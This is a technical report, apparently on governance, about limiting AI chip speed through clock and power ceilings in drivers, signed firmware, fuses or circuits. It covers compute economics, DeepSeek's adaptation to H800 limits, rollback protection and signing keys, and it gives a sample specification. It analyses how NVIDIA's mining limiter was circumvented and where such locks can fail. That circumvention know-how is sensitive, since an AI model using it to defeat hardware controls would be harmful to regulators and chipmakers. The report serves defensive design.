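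Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe, in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, how Meta chose a power limit for each GPU when it planned a 150-megawatt site for NVIDIA's GB200. They regard electricity as a tighter constraint than the supply of AI chips. Their simulations projected that lowering each GPU from 1,200 W to 1,000 W would slow it by 5% but raise the cluster's throughput by 9%. At 900 W, each GPU would be 12% slower, and the cluster would gain only 6%. Meta planned for 960 W, which allowed 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000.

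| Case | Number of chips | Speed per chip | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised chip, 700 W to 350 W | × 2.00 | 75% | × 1.50 |
| Same chip, with 300 W of other equipment | × 1.54 | 75% | × 1.15 |
| Meta's GB200 projection, 1,200 W to 960 W | × 1.16 | 96% | × 1.11 |

Other limits reduced the gain. Meta deployed only about 83,000 GPUs because its network switches had a limited number of connections. The network between the GPUs took 8–9% of the site's power, and cooling took more, with summer peaks that sometimes exceeded the plan. After installation, Ardestani and colleagues measured the actual power draw, found spare capacity and raised the limit to 1,020 W, which improved performance by 2–3%.

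Results are similar on the older A100. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *The Joule Point*, tested 20 models and found that the chip used the least energy per inference at about 46% of its rated power. On a 1-megawatt supply, capped A100s would serve about 50% more inferences than uncapped ones, counting only GPU board power. Counting another 100 to 200 W per GPU for other equipment reduces the energy saving from 29% to 12–18%, even at the best setting for the whole server. A saving of that size allows 14–22% more work from the same electricity.

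The largest omission is the price of the chips. Apartsin and Aperstein estimate that a $12,000 A100 would have to run for about 43 years before its electricity cost as much as the chip. Doubling the number of chips to gain 50% more compute therefore makes sense only for an owner who can't get more power. They conclude that running chips near full power is right where power is plentiful and money for chips is short.

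A power ceiling doesn't cause the increase by itself, because any owner of unlocked chips can choose a lower setting, as Meta did. A 960 W ceiling would not have hurt Meta at the planning stage, but it would later have prevented the 2–3% gain from going to 1,020 W. The danger is that a seller or regulator treats capped chips as harmless and lets a buyer with limited electricity have many more of them.

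### How DeepSeek adapted to the H800

Developers can also change their software and models to suit weaker hardware. The H800 is the best-documented case, although NVIDIA did not restrict its clock. NVIDIA instead cut the speed of the connections between GPUs in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and reduced its 64-bit arithmetic performance, which matters little for AI.

Slow links were a serious problem for V3 because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token to a few of them. The experts were on different GPUs across eight servers, so tokens constantly had to move between GPUs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1, so a GPU that did one and then the other would have spent about half its time on data transfer.

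DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule that let each GPU compute on one batch while it exchanged data for another, which hid most of the communication time. They avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each matrix multiplication across several GPUs, because it needs fast links. They also changed the model so that each token could use experts on at most four of the eight servers, which meant its data crossed the slower network between servers at most four times. Each server also had eight fast network cards, one per GPU, to compensate further.

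With these changes, Zhao and colleagues report, up to 20 processor blocks on each H800 handled communication during training and weren't available for arithmetic. DeepSeek still completed the full training in 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and trial runs. It reported performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without a matching run on H100s, nobody can say how much the slower links reduced training efficiency.

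A clock ceiling would be harder to work around by rescheduling, because the arithmetic itself would take longer. But DeepSeek also reduced the amount of arithmetic, which helps under any limit on speed. V3 has 671 billion weights and uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so training takes about 250 billion operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, takes 2,448 billion.

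### Training over slow links

If an owner can't put enough chips in one building, it may be able to spread training across several. Ordinary training exchanges data at every step, so it needs fast links. A family of methods called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange their accumulated changes.

Less frequent exchange keeps the GPUs busier but makes the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports training a model with 1.5 billion weights on eight GPUs over simulated consumer internet connections. When the GPUs exchanged changes every 100 steps, utilisation was 36%. Exchanging every 1,000 steps raised utilisation to 85%, but it also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 18.65 to 28.17. The study's proposed variants let GPUs keep working during exchanges, and the models improved faster per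 hour of training.

The method has worked at a larger scale. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers pre-trained over ordinary internet links. It was competitive with models trained in central clusters, including Meta's LLaMA-2 family, though the models differed in training data and methods. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so this comparison doesn't show that distributed training can match the newest models.

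Large companies could use much faster links between their own sites. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Because sites could be linked this way, a regulator who counts the chips in each building separately would understate the relevant fleet, which is everything an owner can connect.

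Only so many chips can usefully share one training run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data becomes a serious obstacle once a run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. V3's main training stage used less than a five-thousandth of that, so a buyer using more chips to make up for slower ones in a run of V3's size would be far from the limit.

### When a per-chip limit binds

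The main objection to per-chip limits is that buyers will add more chips. Ansari makes a similar point about export controls, which by themselves can't stop a restricted buyer from combining many weaker chips. A per-chip limit constrains the owner only if they can't get enough extra chips or time to make up for it.

Chips may be scarce, and a company that can't buy more of them can't replace the speed that a lock removes. In April 2026, The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were all seeking Huawei's Ascend 950 after DeepSeek released V4, which runs on it. DeepSeek expected shortages to last until Huawei increased production. In October, Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". This constraint may not last, however. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek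 V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes plans to train the next model mainly on Huawei chips, to which a lock in NVIDIA's firmware wouldn't apply.

A limit also constrains a small holder, such as a university with a few dozen GPUs and no budget for more, unless it can rent unlocked chips elsewhere. It matters less to an owner with no fixed deadline, who can let a job run 25% longer. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026) relies on flexible deadlines to trade GPU speed for lower power. A company trying to release a model before its competitors has less room for delay.

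Extra chips are least useful for work that needs fast responses. Twice as many chips can serve twice as many users, but each user still waits for a slow chip. Apartsin and Aperstein found that each request took 1.24 times as long at the A100's most efficient power limit. *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) finds that lower power delays the first token of an answer more than the later ones. An operator can divide a model among more GPUs to speed up each answer, but the links between the GPUs then limit the speed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second for each user over the network between its servers. With the much faster links of NVIDIA's GB200 system, the theoretical maximum is about 1,200.

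Even when a limit binds, it may only delay a developer. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, doubling every six months, then halving the speed of its whole fleet delays its reaching any given amount of compute by six months. A 20% cut delays it by about two months. That delay may be useful to a government that wants time to prepare, and the buyer still has to pay for the extra chips and power. The delay grows if the ceiling stays fixed while unrestricted chips improve. By Meta's projection, a GB200 at full power does 2.5 times the work of an H100, so a buyer held to H100 speed would get only 40% as much work from each chip as a buyer with unrestricted GB200s.

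DeepSeek's later record weakly supports the idea of a delay. V3 came out in December 2024 and V4 only in April 2026. Before V4's release, a fund manager quoted in Daily Sabah's *Industry awaits DeepSeek's new model seen as test of China's AI* blamed the wait on limited access to NVIDIA's best chips. An analyst in the same article pointed to the work of adapting the software to Chinese chips. Some reports alleged that DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled NVIDIA hardware, which NVIDIA called far-fetched. In DeepSeek's own tests, published in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 matched leading closed models on many reasoning benchmarks.

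## Placing the limit in the driver, signed firmware, fuses or circuit

A GPU maker can put a clock ceiling or power limit in the driver, in signed firmware, in fuses or in the chip's circuits. Limits placed later in this list are generally harder for the owner to remove, but also slower to introduce and harder to correct.

### In the driver

NVIDIA and AMD already let administrators limit clock speeds and power through the driver, for example with NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool. Changing these settings requires root access (the administrator account on a Linux computer), and anyone with that access can also undo them. Some settings also reset on their own. NVIDIA says the power limit on modules that combine a GPU with a companion processor returns to its default whenever the driver unloads.

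Like NVIDIA's, AMD's driver works within a permitted range. The Linux kernel documentation's *GPU Power/Thermal Controls and Monitoring* lists a minimum, a maximum and a selected power cap for AMD GPUs, along with valid ranges for clocks and voltages. But an administrator can also use the driver to upload a new power table, and on at least one recent generation, the driver reads its upper limits for overclocking from such a table. If the owner can replace the permitted range as well as the setting, the range doesn't constrain them unless the firmware makes its own check.

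An owner can also change the driver itself. In May 2022 NVIDIA announced an open-source version of its Linux kernel driver, which any competent programmer can edit and rebuild. According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, NVIDIA first moved the driver's "secrets" into the GSP, a controller on the GPU, so that publishing the code would not reveal them. A maker that wants to protect a speed limit likewise has reason to move it there.

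A driver limit can still constrain people who rent a GPU, provided the cloud company keeps control of the driver. Some rental arrangements give the customer that control. In NVIDIA's confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's data from the cloud company, the customer's own virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*).

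A maker can quickly add a limit to chips already in use through an ordinary driver release, and change it in the next one. A driver limit suits an owner who wants to control an electricity bill, but it does not stop an owner who wants to remove it.

### In signed firmware

Signed firmware is the first place where a limit can hold against the owner, who can't run an altered copy.

This only works if every piece of firmware passes a check by something the chip already trusts. The most detailed public account of that process for NVIDIA GPUs is in the Linux kernel's documentation for nova-core, a new open-source driver. Fernandes, an engineer at NVIDIA, wrote much of it, though it draws only on public sources and could change with later chips. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* and *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* pages describe how a GPU of the Ampere generation, which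 includes the A100, starts up:

1. The boot ROM runs first. This is a small program that the maker hardwires into the chip, so nobody can alter it later.
2. The boot ROM checks the signature on a program called FWSEC, which is part of the BIOS on the GPU board. If the signature is valid, FWSEC runs at the highest of three privilege levels, with access to almost everything on the chip.
3. FWSEC verifies the firmware for other controllers and loads it. One of them, the power-management unit, typically runs a script that performs critical hardware initialisation. The driver has to wait until this stage is complete.
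4. At the driver's request, FWSEC reserves a protected region of the GPU's memory and puts power-management data there. Only code at the highest privilege level can access that region.
5. Another program at the highest level checks the signature on the GSP's firmware and starts it. The GSP then manages the GPU, and the driver sends its requests there.

The data in the fourth step matters most for a speed limit. An earlier draft of the *nova-core* documentation describes it as "things like voltage/frequency curves", which pair each clock frequency with the voltage it needs. A maker could limit clock speed by ending the curve at the highest permitted frequency.

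NVIDIA shortened the sequence with Hopper, the generation of the H100. A dedicated security processor now starts from its own boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that the driver sends this processor a single message containing the next firmware's location, a hash (a short digest that changes if the file changes), a public key and a signature. The security processor checks the signature and starts that firmware, which then checks and starts the GSP's main firmware. Gu and colleagues add that some boards carry a separate security chip, which also checks the security processor's own firmware.

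A valid signature doesn't prove who signed a message if the public key came with it, because a forger could send their own key and a matching signature. The chip needs its own record of which key to accept. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* guide for Jetson Orin, a small computer for building into other devices, describes one way to store that record, by burning a hash of the correct public key into fuses.

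A maker could put the ceiling in the BIOS on the GPU board or in the GSP's firmware. A limit in the BIOS stays in place whichever driver the owner installs. The GSP's firmware normally comes with the driver, which loads it when the GPU starts, so a limit there would reach existing chips with the next driver update. But an owner who reinstalled an earlier driver would also get the earlier firmware, which would still have a valid signature.

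NVIDIA's boards keep some settings, such as memory error correction and the confidential-computing mode, outside the signed code in a small configuration store called the InfoROM. An administrator can change these settings without new firmware, so a speed ceiling shouldn't be stored there.

Signed firmware must also be the only way to change the clock speed. Software controls a GPU through registers, which are small storage cells in the hardware. Gu and colleagues note that in ordinary operation the host's administrators can read and change many of them directly. The researchers read about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the addresses, or about 330,000, returned non-zero values. With confidential computing on, a hardware firewall hid almost all of these, and only 1,042 addresses returned non-zero values. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of these registers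 do, so an outsider can't tell whether any of them affects the clock. A regulator would need the maker to say in writing whether any do, and would then need to test the answer.

### How signed firmware slowed Nouveau

Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, provides good evidence that firmware signatures can control a chip's speed. GPUs often start at low clocks, and software has to raise them, a step Linux developers call reclocking. On several older generations, Nouveau can reclock the GPU if the user selects a performance level by hand.

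That changed in 2014 with NVIDIA's second-generation Maxwell chips, which required signed firmware. NVIDIA supplied some firmware for Nouveau, but none that let the driver raise the clocks. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source* reported that cards from the next generation, Pascal, would also run at their start-up clocks, "which are usually very low". Phoronix's *Open-Source NVIDIA Outlook Brighter Due To GSP Firmware, But Major Challenges Remain* later blamed signed firmware and the lack of reclocking for years of poor performance.

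NVIDIA's GPUs from the Turing generation of 2018 onwards have a GSP that can take over power management, and NVIDIA has released signed firmware for it. Nouveau gained support for this firmware in November 2023, for Linux 6.7, and can now change clocks automatically on Turing and later chips. But its developers still don't control the clocks. Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7* points out that Nouveau now depends on more closed-source code from NVIDIA. If NVIDIA put a limit in that code, it would apply to Nouveau too.

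Older chips didn't benefit, because they lack a suitable GSP. Nouveau's status page, *Accelerated Open Source driver for NVIDIA GPUs*, gives "little hope" of reclocking for second-generation Maxwell, Pascal and Volta (the V100's generation). NVIDIA's signature requirement has kept experienced programmers from controlling the clocks on those chips for about a decade.

Nouveau's experience is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because its developers wanted a driver they could publish and maintain, and anyone who needed full speed could install NVIDIA's own. An AI company with thousands of locked GPUs would have no such alternative and far more money to spend.

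The Nouveau case also suggests a good design for a lock. The driver was slow because the chips started at a low clock speed and needed signed firmware to raise it. A chipmaker can likewise set a low starting clock and let only signed firmware raise it to the ceiling. If the firmware is missing or damaged, the chip stays slow.

### Rollback protection

A signature shows that the maker approved a piece of firmware at some point, but not that the maker still does. Suppose release 11 has no speed limit and release 12 adds one. Both have valid signatures, so an owner could install release 12, show it to an inspector and then go back to release 11.

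Rollback protection stops a chip from running older firmware by using a counter that can only go up. At start-up, the chip compares the firmware's release number with the counter and blocks the firmware if its number is lower. Once the counter reaches 12, for example, release 11 won't run on that chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this feature critical to any firmware-based rule that changes over time.

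Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, builds on the same feature in a proposal for chips that stop working without a valid licence. Petrie's design requires three things of a chip:

- **Firmware verification**, so that the chip won't run modified firmware.
- **Rollback protection**, so that it won't run an old release without the restriction.
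- **Secure non-volatile memory**, which keeps its contents without power and which an attacker can't easily rewrite.

The secure memory is necessary because the counter has to survive a restart. Ordinary flash memory isn't enough, because even if the chip signed the stored number, an owner could copy the memory while the counter stood at 11 and restore it later. Fuses prevent this because nobody can unburn them. If each step of the counter burns one fuse, 64 fuses allow 64 steps over the chip's life. Petrie's design also uses the secure memory to record which licences a chip has used, whereas a fixed speed ceiling needs it only for the counter.

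Petrie believes the H100 already has all three features. The evidence is an NVIDIA product brief, which describes a security chip that provides "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation" for the GPU's firmware ROM. That description concerns the memory on the board, so a maker that put its limit in the GSP's firmware would have to show that a rollback counter also covers that firmware.

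A specification for rollback protection has to state whether firmware may run when its release number equals the stored value. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) requires the number to be greater than the stored value, while Petrie also describes the stored value as the minimum permissible version, which would allow an equal number. If the maker and the regulator read the rule differently, the chip might run a release it should refuse or refuse one it should run.

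The counter also doesn't block a flawed release until it moves past that release. If release 12 turns out to have a security hole, the maker can fix it in release 13, but any chip whose counter is at 12 can still run release 12. Petrie therefore recommends that outside auditors and researchers test each release thoroughly before the maker signs it.

### Adding a firmware limit to chips already sold

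The maker can load the restricted firmware and set the counter on new chips at the factory. A chip already in a customer's data centre still has its counter at or below the version number of the last unrestricted release, so it can keep running that release until someone installs the restricted firmware and advances the counter. Both steps happen on the owner's machine, and the owner can decline to take them.

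Petrie suggests that a government could compel owners to update. Failing that, the government could make the update a condition of favourable treatment in later export applications, or the maker could make it a condition of the warranty. An owner could then use attestation to prove that the counter had moved. These incentives should work on a company that wants to buy more chips or keep its warranty, but not on a buyer of smuggled GPUs, who has no warranty or export approval to lose.

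Refusing updates probably gets harder over time. According to Phoronix, the interface between the driver and the GSP's firmware isn't stable between releases, so an owner who keeps old firmware may have to keep an old driver too. Eventually that driver may not support the software the owner wants to run. This happens slowly, though, and a company with good engineers could keep using an old driver for years.

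The engineering could be quick. Petrie's rough estimate is three months for a proof of concept of the licensing firmware, six months for a more robust version, and deployment within a year. A fixed ceiling is simpler because it needs no licences or meter. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a regulator would need substantial help from the chip's designer, because chip designs are proprietary and the chip accepts only signed updates.

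### Who holds the signing key

A signature check gives control of the firmware to whoever holds the signing key, which for existing GPUs is the maker, not the owner. Anyone else who obtained the key could sign firmware without a limit, and every chip that trusted the key would accept it. Petrie worries that the key might be stolen, and that employees might add a hidden weakness to a release or sign a modified one. The maker can revoke a stolen key, but only chips that receive the revocation will stop accepting it.

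A regulator may not want to depend on the maker alone. In Petrie's proposal, the regulator signs licences with its own key, and the chip checks them against the matching public key in the maker's signed firmware. The owner can't substitute another key, but the maker could do so by signing a new release. To give the regulator a veto over new releases, the boot ROM would have to require signatures from both the maker and the regulator. Chips without that feature would need a new design.

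Petrie also suggests dividing the regulator's power among several bodies, for example by requiring two-thirds of them to sign each licence. Applying the same rule to firmware could make one stolen key less dangerous, but it would delay urgent security fixes. The maker could avoid some of the delay by putting the speed limit in a small separate file that needs the regulators' signatures, and signing the rest of the firmware without them. The regulators would still have to inspect each release, because new firmware could be written to ignore the file.

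### In fuses

Because fuses are permanent, later firmware can't erase a value stored in them. NVIDIA already relies on this to identify individual GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, it burns a unique secret key into each H100 during manufacturing.

The maker stores a clock ceiling by burning a number into a group of fuses, which the clock controller reads at start-up. Eight fuses can represent 256 values, enough to set a ceiling anywhere up to 2,550 MHz in steps of 10 MHz.

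A clock ceiling stored in fuses needs to be encoded so that burning more fuses can only lower it. Nobody can unburn a fuse, but someone with access to the burning mechanism could burn more of them. If the fuses store the ceiling itself in steps of 10 MHz, a 1,000 MHz ceiling is the number 100, or 01100100 in binary, where each 1 is a burned fuse. Burning the first fuse as well would change the number to 228 and raise the ceiling to 2,280 MHz. If the fuses instead store how far the ceiling lies below the chip's top clock speed, every additional burn lowers the ceiling.

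Fuses only store the limit, so something else has to enforce it. If firmware does, a flaw in that firmware can let someone bypass the limit. A circuit that reads the fuses directly avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on firmware.

If a design already reads its maximum clock from fuses, the maker can set the limit when it tests each chip, with little delay. One design can then serve several markets, much as Intel's Pentiums served several price levels. But mistakes are permanent. If a government later permits a higher speed, chips fused for the old limit can't reach it, and unsold chips limited for one market can't be sold at full speed in another.

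A fuse limit can be added after sale only if the chip has spare fuses and signed firmware can burn them. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of fuse bits may be unused. The owner would still have to install the firmware that burns them.

### In the circuit

The maker can also enforce the limit in circuitry that generates or checks the clock. A cycle-counting circuit like the one in Intel's overclocking patent could do this without instructions from firmware. A limit that exists only as wiring would require a different chip for each permitted speed, so it makes more sense to store the limit in fuses and enforce it with a circuit.

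If a single circuit checks the clock speed, an attacker has only that circuit to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of redundant and varied security blocks throughout a chip. Those blocks control whether the chip can run at all, but a chipmaker could distribute clock checks in a similar way.

No one can add such circuits to a finished chip. Petrie expected a more secure hardware version of the licensing scheme to take two to four years, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that new accelerators take even longer to displace old ones. The hardware version would also need considerable work from a leading chip designer. Before outsiders could trust it, they would have to investigate the design, the manufacturing and how the keys got into the chip. The cache limits that Ma and Forzani studied belong in this category too.

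| Placement | Who can raise the limit | Can the maker add it after sale? | Time to introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Anyone with administrator access | Yes, but the owner can remove it | One driver release |
| Signed firmware | Whoever holds the signing key | Yes, if the owner installs it and advances the counter | Months |
| Fuses | Nobody, if the encoding only allows reductions | Only with spare fuses and the owner's cooperation | A factory step, if the design already reads such fuses |
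| Circuit | Nobody, or only through fuses or firmware that it reads | No | Years |

A chip can have limits at several of these levels, and the lowest limit applies. For a new data-centre GPU, a sensible combination is a maximum set in fuses, a circuit that enforces it, and an equal or lower ceiling in signed firmware. The regulator can then tighten the firmware ceiling without new chips, and someone with a stolen signing key can't raise the speed above the maximum set in the fuses.

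### A sample specification

The example below uses an imaginary 700 W GPU that can perform 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 2,000 MHz. A regulator wants to halve that rate, so the core-clock ceiling is 1,000 MHz. A 350 W power limit serves as a backup in case the clock ceiling fails. The idealised chip would draw only 175 W at half its clock, so this limit leaves room for the extra power that real chips need. At full load, the power limit alone would hold the idealised chip to about 75% of its top clock.

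All the values are illustrative.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Permitted peak rate | 500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, excluding gains from skipping zeros. No other format may exceed the rate in the approved list. |
| Processor blocks | Fuses fix the number of enabled blocks. |
| Maximum core clock | 1,000 MHz. A circuit counts actual clock cycles against a reference clock every 10 milliseconds, and no period may average more than 1,000 MHz. |
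| Maximum power | 350 W for the whole board, averaged over one second. The maker tests this with arithmetic-heavy and memory-heavy programs. |
| Location of the limits | Fuses hold the absolute clock maximum. Signed firmware holds the clock ceiling and power limit now in force. |
| Owner's settings | The owner may choose any lower supported clock or power limit. No driver command, configuration value or register open to the host can raise either ceiling. |
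| Accepted firmware | Only releases on the regulator's approved list, starting with release 12. The list gives each release's number and hash. |
| Rollback counter | The factory sets the counter to 12. The chip refuses any release whose number is lower than the counter. The counter uses one fuse per step and has 64 steps. |
| Updates | The chip starts the new release successfully before it advances the counter, so a failed update doesn't disable it. Each security fix includes a deadline for advancing the counter. |
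| Behaviour on error | If a signature is invalid, the chip doesn't start. If it can't read a limit, or its clock measurements disagree, it drops to its slowest supported clock and records the fault. It never returns to full speed by default. |
| Signing keys | The maker and the regulator each hold one key, stored offline, and two people must authorise each use. The boot ROM requires both signatures on every release. |
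| Evidence for inspectors | The chip can produce a signed report of its identity, firmware release, counter value and both ceilings. |

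## Judging how a lock can fail

A lock can meet the sample specification and still fail. A reviewer can sort these failures into five kinds: vendor mistakes, such as an employee signing the wrong file; loss of signing keys or source code, such as a thief copying a key; flaws in the signature check; physical alteration of the board; and parts the lock doesn't cover or uses of the chip the specification omits.

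For each kind of failure, the reviewer should ask whether breaking the lock on one chip makes it easy to break on the rest, whether the maker can fix the flaw remotely, and what evidence the break leaves. The first question usually matters most. If removing a lock takes a technician a day per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would take one technician about 40 working years. If removal takes only a file, the owner can copy it to all 10,000 with almost no extra work.

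### NVIDIA's mining limiter

NVIDIA's attempt to slow cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards shows how a restriction fares when thousands of owners have a financial reason to defeat it. Miners compute huge numbers of hashes, and the currency's network pays them in new coins. In early 2021, Ethereum was the main currency mined on GPUs. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) put the earnings from one RTX 3090, NVIDIA's top gaming card, at about $15 a day. Professional miners were buying cards by the pallet while shops ran out.

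On 18 February 2021, NVIDIA announced that it would limit its next card, the RTX 3060, to about half its normal Ethereum mining rate to leave more cards for gamers. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, explained that the driver would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and limit the card's hash rate. NVIDIA also launched a separate line of mining processors that couldn't drive a display.

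Smith and Cutress predicted trouble the same day because the limiter seemed to be in the driver. Miners would need to alter only one driver, and everyone with an RTX 3060 could then use it. NVIDIA answered that "a secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS prevented users from removing the limiter. It also said that going back to an older driver wouldn't help, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*. A claim in March that Chinese miners had cracked the limiter was false, as The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021) reported.

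The limiter failed that month because NVIDIA released a driver that lacked part of the limiting code, not because a miner broke it. The driver was a development version released to programmers and people who test early versions of Windows. The cards check signatures to keep out altered drivers, but Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that they accepted this one because NVIDIA had made and signed it. NVIDIA said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

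Withdrawing the driver achieved little because it had no expiry date and copies were already circulating, so Windows users could keep mining with it indefinitely. Smith estimated the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at around $5 a day. The damage was only partial, because industrial miners prefer Linux and some of the driver's other checks for mining still worked.

NVIDIA repaired the lock only in new cards, shipping RTX 3060s from mid-May that required a newer driver. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that the company had burned a fuse or two in the new chips so that they would not run older BIOS versions, and that the newer BIOS would not work with older drivers. If so, NVIDIA applied rollback protection at the factory, and owners could not decline it. The revised cards had the same name and labels as the old ones.

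Later in May, Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that NVIDIA was extending the limiter to newly made versions of three faster cards. These did get a label, "Lite Hash Rate", and AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle* reported that their BIOS also required a minimum driver version. Cards of the same models that NVIDIA had already sold, starting the previous autumn, stayed unrestricted.

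Miners recovered the speed lost to the limiter in stages. In August 2021, the developers of a popular mining program raised the hash rate of limited cards from 50% to about 70% of the unrestricted rate, a 40% gain per card. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's mining limiter hacked* noted that the program worked with NVIDIA's latest drivers on both Windows and Linux. A Russian hardware site reported that RTX 3060s were disappearing from shops and that prices for the rest had jumped.

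In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash claimed to have fully removed NVIDIA's cryptomining limit. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) described the workaround as covering some cards, and TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked* warned that the site's staff had no limited card to test the claim on. NVIDIA responded with a driver update, covered in Tyson's *Nvidia's Latest Driver Update Tackles Cryptomining Crack*, but miners whose cards already ran at full speed had no reason to install it.

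On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining. A month later, NVIDIA dropped its mining limiter from a new driver without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that, with the change, an RTX 3080 Ti mining a sister currency went from 75 million to over 103 million hashes per second.

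### What the limiter teaches about clock locks

The mining limiter slowed mining but left games and other programs at full speed, so NVIDIA's software had to infer each program's purpose. In a comment below the article by Smith and Cutress, AnandTech editor Billy Tallis contrasted this with overclocking, which hardware and firmware can measure easily. The partial removal of August 2021 fits that weakness, because it worked with NVIDIA's own drivers and so probably evaded the limiter's detection of mining without a forged signature. A clock ceiling doesn't depend on detecting a workload, so it can't be evaded this way. A lock that slowed only AI training would have the same problem as the mining limiter, because it would have to detect training.

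The March driver matters more for clock locks. Engineers need unrestricted builds for development, and a lock in signed firmware works only if the maker never signs such a build in a form that customers' chips accept. NVIDIA's assurance that users couldn't remove the limiter may well have been true at the time, but it didn't cover what NVIDIA's own staff might release. A maker can reduce the risk by signing development builds with a separate key that only laboratory chips accept. The regulator's signature in the sample specification would also help, provided the regulator tests each release for speed before signing.

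A similar mistake on AI chips would also be hard to repair. Owners who profited from NVIDIA's faulty driver had a strong reason to keep it, and the company could force the newer driver only on cards it hadn't yet shipped. An AI company with restricted chips would be in the same position as the miners, with more at stake.

### Lost keys and source code

The limiter also became the subject of an extortion demand. In early 2022, a group called LAPSUS$ broke into NVIDIA's network. Sophos reported that the alleged thieves claimed to hold about a terabyte of data, including driver and firmware code, and threatened to publish part of it unless NVIDIA removed the limiter from the firmware of every card in the series.

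The leaked material included two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, which criminals soon used to make malware look like NVIDIA software. Both had expired, but ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) warned that this did little to reduce the harm. Operating systems use such certificates to identify the publisher of ordinary software. A GPU checks its firmware against different keys, so the stolen certificates alone didn't let anyone sign GPU firmware.

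Losing the firmware key would be much worse, because one forged release could unlock every chip that trusts the key, and the chips' owners would not want to install the revocation. The regulator could still detect the forged release, because its hash wouldn't match any on the regulator's approved list.

Stolen source code shows a thief where the checks are and how they work, which makes flaws easier to find, though it doesn't let anyone sign firmware. Once the code leaks, the maker can't make it secret again. A reviewer should therefore judge whether the lock would hold against attackers who have read the code, a test that a design fails if it depends on keeping the code secret.

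### Flaws in the signature check

If the code that checks signatures contains an error, the chip may run unapproved firmware. Ansari expects commercial evaders to look for such flaws, such as weak secure boot or mistakes in the code that validates a licence. A working exploit would normally spread to every chip with the same flaw, though more slowly if it needs physical access to the board.

The maker can fix an error in firmware by issuing a signed update and advancing the rollback counter, but an error in the boot ROM stays in every chip already made. That is a good reason to keep the boot ROM short and let outsiders examine it before manufacture.

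Ansari cites Intel's SGX, a feature that isolates sensitive programs inside a processor, as a warning. Researchers repeatedly bypassed it with attacks such as Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. These attacks show that an experienced chip maker can build a security feature over several product generations and still leave flaws in it, though not all of the flaws were errors in a signature check. Ansari also cites work on small controllers in which automated tools rediscovered flaws that people had previously found only by hand. A reviewer could ask for a similar automated search of the lock's firmware.

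This kind of failure can also be the hardest to notice, because firmware that bypasses the check might misreport its own version, depending on which part of the chip produces the signed report.

### Physical alteration

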